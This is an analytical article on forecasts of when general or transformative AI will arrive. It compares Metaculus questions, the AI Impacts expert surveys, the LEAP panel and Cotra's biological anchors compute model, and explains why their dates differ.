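OpenAI's o1 already averaged about 92% on MMLU in 2024, but the 75% minimum for each subject is harder to meet because some questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, including wrong answers in the key, so a flawless virologist might score below 75%. The programming requirement looks easier. The best model in the original 2021 APPS paper solved under 1% of the interview-level problems, whereas AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. But APPS has faulty problems too. Some have several right answers, but the stored test accepts only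 one, so 90% may still be hard to reach. Few developers still report APPS results.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarizes an earlier analysis in which AI was closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and lagged in robotics and coding. Coding has since caught up, so if a single test decides the date, it will probably be the robotics test. The kit has many small parts that a machine has to pick up, align and fasten without breaking, and nobody is known to have shown an AI building one from the instructions.

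The long Turing test could also delay the question's resolution. A judge can ask for a thousand good words on medieval tax law and see whether they arrive in five seconds, so the machine has to hide abilities that people lack. Companies also generally train their assistants to admit to being AI. They could probably train a model to pass, but few would want the publicity from building one that convincingly poses as a person. Robot demonstrations, by contrast, attract customers and investors.

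Since one system has to pass every test, the date depends on whichever test is passed last. If the robot test and the Turing test each had an independent 50% chance of being passed by 2029, the chance of passing both by then would be 25%. In practice the chances are related, because a better model helps with both, but the median for the whole list still tends to be later than the median for its hardest item.

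### How the dates have moved

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast for weakly general AI in July 2023 was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. In April 2022, the median for general AI moved about six years earlier, to 2036, after a run of impressive research papers. The earliest forecasts on the general AI question aren't quite comparable with later ones, because it opened in August 2020, before the APPS benchmark existed, and early forecasters must have seen a different list of tests.

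The later readings are more detailed. The ranges in brackets are quartiles.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | | Metaculus |
| February 22, 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| August 9, 2025 | | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) | Metaculus |
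| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | | Metaculus |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |

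The median forecast for weakly general AI was two and a half years away in July 2023, two years away in December 2024 and still two years away in June 2026. Some of this delay comes from ruling out early dates as they pass, rather than from repeated errors or a loss of faith in AI. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by September 2025. Once that month had passed without it, the median of the remaining probability was the old 62.5th percentile, around early 2028. The actual median in October 2025 was October 2027, so if anything, forecasters expected it slightly sooner than their earlier forecast implied.

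The same arithmetic accounts for most of the slip in the median date for general AI between February 2025 and June 2026. If about 20% of the old probability lay before June 2026, the new median should have been the old 60th percentile, in 2032 or 2033, and it was February 2033. Surprisingly, 16 months of rapid progress in AI did not bring the date forward, although much of that progress was in mathematics and programming, and the question also requires the AI to assemble a model car.

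Then, within about four months at most, the median for the general AI question moved 27 months earlier and the median for the weakly general question moved nearly ten months earlier. The passage of time can't explain this, because it only pushes dates later. The obvious explanation is that forecasters saw how good the 2026 models were. Another is that the mix of forecasters changed. The number of forecasters on the weakly general question rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800 between the last two readings. If those were 100 new people, and they were the latest to forecast, they would hold about 70% of the weight. Both explanations could be true, since impressive new models tend to attract new forecasters.

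### Whether the tests measure general AI

A common complaint is that a system could pass these tests without being general. A company might train a model on coding exercises and exam questions, teach it to imitate a person for two hours, and attach it to a robot that had practiced on similar kits. The resulting system could explain each step it took and still be useless at running a warehouse. Traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the market's creator not feeling comfortable calling the winning system AGI, though the number means little because only a handful of people had traded.

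Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for thinking, has the opposite complaint. He already counted GPT-4 as a weak, slow and forgetful AGI, because it matched an educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He thinks the tests for general AI describe something more like a weak superintelligence. The best argument for writing the tests down is that people who disagree about what they measure can still forecast when a machine will pass them.

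Metaculus forecasters seem to expect AGI to have large effects. Their median forecast is that 39.7% of Americans will be employed five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today. On another question, they expect world economic growth to reach 7.4% a year, more than twice its recent rate. Only 28 people answered the first question and 35 the second, and they may have pictured a more capable system than one that just meets the minimum requirements for AGI.

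A system could also change the economy without passing. An AI could write nearly all of the world's software and still not count as weakly general until it had played *Montezuma's Revenge*. Anthropic's powerful AI has no body, so it might do the world's office work for years before a robot was dexterous enough to assemble the model Ferrari. The rules do leave room for judgment. They accept equivalent demonstrations, and the author and two experts are unlikely to fail a system over a video game if AI has visibly taken over most professional work. That discretion seems sufficient in such an extreme case, but it doesn't help with the years before the change becomes obvious.

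Both medians are probably too late as dates for AI that can do most work at a computer, because forecasters have to allow for the questions' strange rules and the chance that nobody runs the required tests. But the general AI median is probably too early as a date for AI that can do all human work, because assembling a model car takes much less skill than rewiring a house.

### Whether to trust the forecasters

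The forecasters are unpaid volunteers who chose to take part because AI interests them, and such people may expect AGI sooner than most. The steep weighting makes this worse by giving the most weight to those who return often. Skeptics can earn points by correctly forecasting a later date, but the incentive is weak because someone who expects general AI in 2060 would have to wait until then for most of the points.

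The wait also makes it hard for forecasters to learn. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but after nearly seven years, forecasters on the weakly general AI question have learned only that the milestone did not arrive in the early years. The usual reply is that people can build a record on questions that resolve soon and apply the same skill to long-range ones. On Metaculus, the community forecast does well on short-range questions, though not as well as professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a comparison in which AI models were approaching the community forecast by May 2026 but were still far behind the site's professional forecasters.

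However, skill at short-term political questions has not carried over well to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have done well on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that when they expected something in six months, a sensible guess was six to 18 months. This is some evidence that forecasts from people with good general records are too late, though 18 months of fast progress can't show whether the pace will last until 2030.

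Short-term questions about AI itself should be a better guide. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. High scores would count in favor of the people with early dates. They would be weak evidence against someone like Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have a late date because they don't think benchmarks measure progress toward the milestone.

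AI may soon make most of these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that users should no longer have to rely on sites where forecasters try to exploit the wording of resolution criteria. But he considers it an open problem how much the AI forecasters' skill declines on less ordinary questions. Neither people nor AI systems can have a record of dating AGI correctly until it arrives.

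### Sentinel's forecast of superhuman AI

Sentinel is a small group that scans millions of news items for signs of global catastrophe and asks its own panel of forecasters for probabilities. It usually publishes a pooled figure with a range. Sempere (2026), for example, reported a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. The range shows at a glance how widely the estimates vary, which is hard to see on Metaculus.

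*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Metaculus moved in the same direction by a similar amount, but Sentinel's move is not independent confirmation, because both groups had been watching the same year of AI news. "Superhuman" is also ambiguous. It could mean better than top experts at virtually all mental work, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI, or better than people in most fields, which is closer to powerful AI and would make the date less bold.

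Metaculus also asks how long superintelligent AI will take to follow weakly general AI, and the median answer is 28 months, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, about two years after Sentinel's date. This sum is rough, since medians don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the second question. January 2030 is also ten months before Metaculus's median for general AI, so taken literally, the crowd expects superintelligence to exist before any AI passes all the tests for general AI.

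## Expert surveys: what AI researchers and forecasters answer

Anyone can submit a forecast to Metaculus, whereas expert surveys select people whose opinions seem worth having, so their results represent a specific group. The two main sources of expert dates are the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has its own definition of AGI. The median dates are 2047 for HLMI, 2116 for FAOL and 2050 for LEAP's AGI, all decades after Anthropic's date for powerful AI. But researchers put HLMI and FAOL 69 years apart even though the two terms mean nearly the same thing, so the dates depend heavily on the exact question.

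### How the 2023 survey worked

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% took part over three weeks in October, which is a normal response rate for a survey of this size.

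The bigger worry is that people who reply may think differently from people who don't. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance. They also looked up demographic details for many of the people who had not replied, and found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts and doomsayers dominated the survey, but it also means that most participants were working out their answers as they filled in the form.

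The survey randomly assigned questions to its 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. Since the groups were random samples of the same researchers, a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

Each researcher gave three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of points, which gives a smooth curve with room for a long tail of late dates, and then averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first researcher's chance that the milestone arrives within t years, and so on up to Fₙ(t), the group's chance is

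F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the 50% date is the point at which F(t) reaches one half. A gamma curve always gets to 100% in the end, so a researcher who thinks HLMI will never come can only count as someone who expects it very late.

| | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2022 survey | 50% date in 2023 survey | 10% date in 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
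| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 | 10 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 answers of 352 researchers. The HLMI date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those 14 months. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the 2022 one, but researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift.

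Researchers' forecasts for particular abilities changed surprisingly little. Of the 32 tasks that both surveys asked about, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average change was one year. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the new HLMI date probably came more from a general feeling that AI had sped up than from a fresh look at what was left to do.

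### Why similar questions got such different answers

HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, such machines could also do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The survey's averages put FAOL later, so they can't both be right. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions.

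Both questions included instructions to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. They differed mostly in what preceded them. Before answering the FAOL question, researchers estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. Someone who had just given 2070 for surgeons could hardly give 2047 for FAOL. The HLMI group did not do this exercise, which made it easier to read "every task" as "nearly every task" without thinking of the hardest one. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but this is probably the largest part of the explanation.

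They also suggest that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The occupations that researchers named as last to go don't fit this very well. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Surgeons and nurses need hands, but most of the other people on the list work at desks. If robotics had been the main worry, plumbers and electricians ought to have ranked higher. (It may also say something about AI researchers that so many of them expect their own line of work to outlast everyone else's.)

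Some respondents may have given the year when machines will actually have taken all the jobs, even though they were told to answer about feasibility. That would make their FAOL dates later, since hospitals and courts change slowly. Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question, so a researcher who expected a world war would have had reason to give a later date for FAOL. For this difference to explain most of the 69-year gap, however, researchers would have to think that a disruption lasting decades was very likely.

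The gap looks less strange as a ratio of waiting times. Counting from 2023, the HLMI group's dates were 4 years away for a 10% chance and 24 years away for a 50% chance. The FAOL group's were 14 and 93 years away, or about 3.5 and 3.9 times as long.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they began working in it. If a field had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the HLMI answer and far from the FAOL one. This only mildly supports the earlier HLMI date, because each projection covers one area, whereas HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest area. The FAOL group had thought harder about difficult cases, but the HLMI group's answers agree better with what researchers saw in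 their own fields. It is therefore better to quote both dates than to present one alone as "the experts' forecast".

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A second experiment ran through the whole survey. Half the researchers received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities. Asking for years also produced earlier dates in 2016 and 2022.

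A likely reason is that people take hints from the numbers in the question, so seeing 50 years on the form makes it look like a reasonable time to wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The widely cited 2047 date therefore combines 2040 from one half of the sample with 2057 from the other.

The forecast date also depends on which curve is fitted to the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them take judgment. Suppose a researcher gives FAOL a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50, and no answer for the years after 2073. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 97 years, in 2120. A log-normal curve, another common shape with a long tail, fits them nearly as well and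 reaches 50% after about 120 years, in the 2140s.

For this reason, a small change in someone's answers can move a late date by a decade. On the gamma curve in the example, the chance takes about 13 years to rise from 45% to 50%. The safest reading of 2116 is that the FAOL group gave less than even odds for the next 50 years.

### What has happened since 2023

The researchers answered seven months after GPT-4's release, so their answers should be read as a record of what people believed then. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the new answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the general dates kept moving earlier.

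At least one forecast date moved later. In 2023, researchers thought AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 28 years before that date.

The researchers also got the order in which AI would master tasks wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 and prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal in 22. AI has since proved many theorems, but it has not replaced electricians in wiring houses.

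HLMI depends on the slowest task, so subtracting 28 years from every date in the survey would be a mistake. Five of the six tasks that researchers put more than ten years away were intellectual, so they may have dated HLMI as late as 2047 partly because they expected mathematics and research to remain difficult for AI. That reason has mostly disappeared. But the same researchers may have underestimated the difficulty of physical work, which could keep HLMI in the 2040s despite AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

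Some people have long suspected that experts always place AGI about 20 years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the jump to 2047 reflects real progress or just this habit. The earlier surveys don't fit the habit, because the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If the next few surveys still put it about 24 years away, the suspicion will look better founded.

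### Who answers LEAP

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so it can't tell whether any particular researcher has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys the same people about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) chose 339 experts of the kind a government would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists.

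Most of the superforecasters, who are a separate group, qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. The rest qualified by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Members of the general public answer many of the same questions. LEAP's experts put in more effort than most survey respondents. In the first three waves, they typically spent 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their forecasts.

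### What LEAP means by AGI

Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it with several conditions, all of which one system has to meet:

- It is commercially available. A model that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count, however good it is.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025. If workers get better after that, with or without AI, the bar stays where it was.
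- It does so in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors. One stubborn profession is enough to hold up the date.
- Within each occupation, it does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. An AI accountant could be hopeless at one task in ten.
- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. If a person would charge $1,000 for a piece of work, the AI can cost up to $5,000.

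The word "every" makes this standard stricter than it first appears. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and analysts but was a mediocre school counselor would not meet it, though most people would probably already be calling it AGI.

A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, in which a commercial system beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. This requires much greater skill, but not in every occupation, and doesn't mention cost. Panelists more likely worked from the longer definition, since it has the base year and cost limit that a survey question needs. If they were instead thinking of the best people in the world, 2050 would be a date for something much closer to Anthropic's powerful AI, and definitions would explain less of the gap between the two forecasts.

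### Forecasting what a panel will say

Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which that would happen. They were therefore forecasting the panel's opinion rather than the arrival of AGI itself. LEAP is a three-year project, so they had to imagine a similar panel still meeting decades from now.

This probably adds some delay. To check every condition, someone would have to compare the AI with good professionals in hundreds of occupations, and a cautious panel might wait for the results. Panelists could also decide sooner if they ignored the detailed conditions and voted on a general impression. Either effect should be a few years, which is small compared with a wait of 24 years.

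A question of this kind has already caused one error. In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030, and Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" scenario, the closest to what leaders of AI companies expect, a 23% chance. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that experts had actually estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

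The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, that 90% of panelists would recognize it if it came, and that otherwise only 5% would choose "rapid". The most likely share of the vote is then 5%, which would be a fair answer even though the expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and announcement, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question doesn't have this problem, because panelists gave the probability that a majority will agree.

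### LEAP's dates

The experts' median of 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065) is conditional on a majority agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median was 2047.

Panelists also rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so the top two levels together are close to what other forecasters call transformative AI. Experts gave those two levels a combined 35%, well above the about 20% that their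 other answers imply for LEAP AGI by 2039. Apparently many of them think AI could transform the world before it can do every desk job well.

On questions where panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to the spread within each expert's forecast and 51% to differences between experts. For example, experts disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. In 2025, the median expert gave this a 60% chance, a quarter gave it more than 81%, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

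### How LEAP's forecasts have done

It is too early to judge the 2050 date, but the target dates of several shorter forecasts have passed or are close. The first row uses METR's time horizon. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days.

| Forecast | Median or typical answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3 hours (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, 2026 |
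| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% in September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The outcomes for mathematics, revenue and work tasks come from Todd, who took part in LEAP and scored its forecasts in October 2026. The misses are all in the same direction and have a common cause, because the same models that did well at mathematics brought in the revenue. They are therefore more like one large surprise than several separate ones. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have had large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

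The time-horizon forecast is the most informative because panelists made it only this spring. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of December, which would require the record to double about 1.2 times in a little over eight months, or once every seven months. That is almost exactly the long-run rate, so the median expert seems to have extended the slower of METR's two trends. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. If growth continued from there at the long-run rate, the record would reach about seven hours by the end of the year, twice the experts' forecast. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October 2026 he thought this was on track.

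This measurement is rough, as METR's usually are. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitted curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If an AI fails a few one-minute tasks, the curve slopes more gently, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by as much as 100%. If the measurement is too low for this reason, the real horizon could be well over three hours, which would make the experts' forecast look worse.

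LEAP also asked when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' answer seems inconsistent with their forecast of 3.4 hours for December 2026. Getting from there to eight hours takes 1.2 more doublings, or seven to nine months at the long-run rate, but experts allowed at least three years. Some of them may have doubted that METR would have suitable tasks, since none of its current ones takes longer than 30 hours. The median expert on one question may also not be the median expert on the other. But the simplest explanation is that many experts extrapolate a trend to the end of the year and expect it to flatten after that. Someone who expects progress on software tasks to flatten in 2027 will therefore give a late date for AGI.

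### What expertise in AI is worth

AI researchers know what current methods can do and where they fail. To predict when HLMI will arrive, they would also need to know how much companies will spend, how quickly robots will improve, what work in other professions involves, and how to turn all this into a probability. Few people know all of that. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that experts in many fields forecast poorly.

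Some patterns in the answers have little to do with technical knowledge. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other researchers did, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys found similar differences. In LEAP's first waves, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, which suggests that a deep understanding of neural networks isn't what is most important for predicting when AGI will arrive.

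Surveying a large group cancels out individual errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. In 2025 nearly everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so a survey ten times as large would have missed by the same amount.

The superforecasters' early misses show that forecasting skill has not been a reliable substitute either, although superforecasters seem to learn quickly. In LEAP's first three waves, they expected slightly less progress than the experts. Between the summer of 2025 and Wave 8, they raised their average rating of AI's impact by 0.39 levels, compared with 0.20 for experts. In Wave 8, their dates for both AGI and eight-hour tasks were a little earlier than the experts'.

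Perhaps the most useful skill is forecasting AI specifically, rather than building it or forecasting events such as elections. Ajeya Cotra, who specializes in forecasting AI, came third among 421 entrants in the contest on 2025 AI progress that Epoch AI analyzed. But one good result could be luck, and many people who study AI forecasting disagree with one another about AGI.

Experts have expected AI to gain new abilities later than it did, but have been roughly right about its effect on the wider economy. LEAP AGI is defined mostly by what AI can do, with some conditions about sale and cost, so there is a fair case for moving the 2050 date earlier. The scores don't show how much earlier, because a forecaster who was two or three years late about a mathematics benchmark might be two or 20 years late about every desk job. LEAP keeps a record of each panelist's forecasts, so by the time it ends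 in 2028, the Forecasting Research Institute could give the most weight to the people whose forecasts had come closest, which should work better than taking a plain median.

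## Compute-based models of transformative AI

To build a compute-based model, a forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI, projects how many operations a developer could afford in each future year, and finds the first year when a developer could afford enough. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this as treating computing power as a key bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about intelligence with a quantity that can be counted. Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a date, but a compute-based model makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone can change one and see how the forecast changes.

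The method is older than modern AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

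The best-known modern compute-based model comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, though she warns that it doesn't represent his views.

### What Cotra was dating

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantifies that comparison as economic growth ten times as fast as today's. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years.

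In 2020, she pictured such growth coming from AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Powerful AI has to do a similar range of work, but to a much higher standard.

Her model gives the year in which someone could afford to train such a system, not the year in which the growth would happen. Companies would still have to build the system and put it to work. The date therefore belongs with dates for abilities, such as powerful AI and LEAP AGI, even though the milestone is defined by its effect.

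### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so Cotra looked for quantities in biology that might resemble the computation required. She called these anchors. Three of her six anchors assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and for these she used the formula

training operations = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the system performs per second when it runs at human speed. She centered her estimate of F on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. D is the number of examples the system needs to learn from, which rises with the size of the network. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience each example takes.

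H measures how slowly feedback arrives in training, and it was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one learning to run research projects might need months of experience to get feedback on a single decision. METR's time horizon, by contrast, describes a finished AI. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible for H, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons. The short-horizon version has a median H of 32 seconds and a median requirement of 10³¹ operations, which implies about 30 trillion examples.

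| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the operations a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, about five years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about nine hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
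| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Every operation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because AI learns much less efficiently than people do. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

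That gave 10²⁷, and a further adjustment raised the median to 10²⁸. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million. If a little more computation were enough to transform the world economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. Cotra therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that a typical one had a brain like a nematode worm's, performing 10,000 operations a second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

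She chose the weights by judgment. She favored the medium horizon because tasks with feedback over hours or days seemed much more useful than tasks with feedback over seconds, and because training tricks might make year-long examples unnecessary. Altogether, she gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough. She gave a 10% chance that even evolution's total compute would fall short, and assumed that in that case transformative AI won't arrive this century.

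### From operations to a date

All these requirements are for 2020 algorithms. As researchers find better ones, the same result takes fewer operations. Forecasters usually account for this with effective compute, the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer who performs 10²⁶ operations with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has used 10²⁷ operations of effective compute.

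Her best-guess inputs for affordability were:

- Hardware. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and the price of an operation halves every two and a half years.
- Algorithms. The number of operations required halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.
- Spending. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The figure then doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of a leading economy's GDP.

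She did not model outside events, such as regulation, that might halt research. Her dates therefore apply only if nobody deliberately stops progress, as do the AI Futures Project's recent dates.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, rounds the median to 2050. She also ran the model with inputs she considered conservative or aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports the chance by 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones. The conservative median was 2090, so someone who accepted her method could still disagree with her by decades.

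### A worked crossing date

A stripped-down version of the calculation shows why. Let R be the required number of operations and C the number in the largest training run today. If spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency grow each year by factors of s, h and a, the wait in years is

t = log(R / C) / log(s × h × a)

A simple example starts in 2020 with C = 10²³, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and takes the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴, which is 300 billion times larger. If spending grows 1.4-fold a year and the other two factors grow 1.3-fold each, close to Cotra's long-run rates, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year and reaches the requirement in just under 31 years, around 2051. This is very near her median, but partly by luck, since the example leaves out her jump in spending to $1 billion by 2025, her ceiling on spending and all her uncertainty.

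If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, and nothing else changes, effective compute grows 5.5-fold a year. The wait for transformative AI then falls to under 16 years, which moves the date from 2051 to 2036.

The same arithmetic gives a date for each anchor. The last column uses 10.7-fold annual growth, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI's data and projections.

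| Anchor | 2.4-fold a year | 5.5-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2031 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2048 | 2034 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2051 | 2036 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2060 | 2040 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2068 | 2044 | 2037 |

The evolution anchor requires ten billion times as much compute as the short-horizon anchor. Faster growth in effective compute narrows the gap between the dates they imply, from 27 years at the slowest growth rate to about ten at the fastest.

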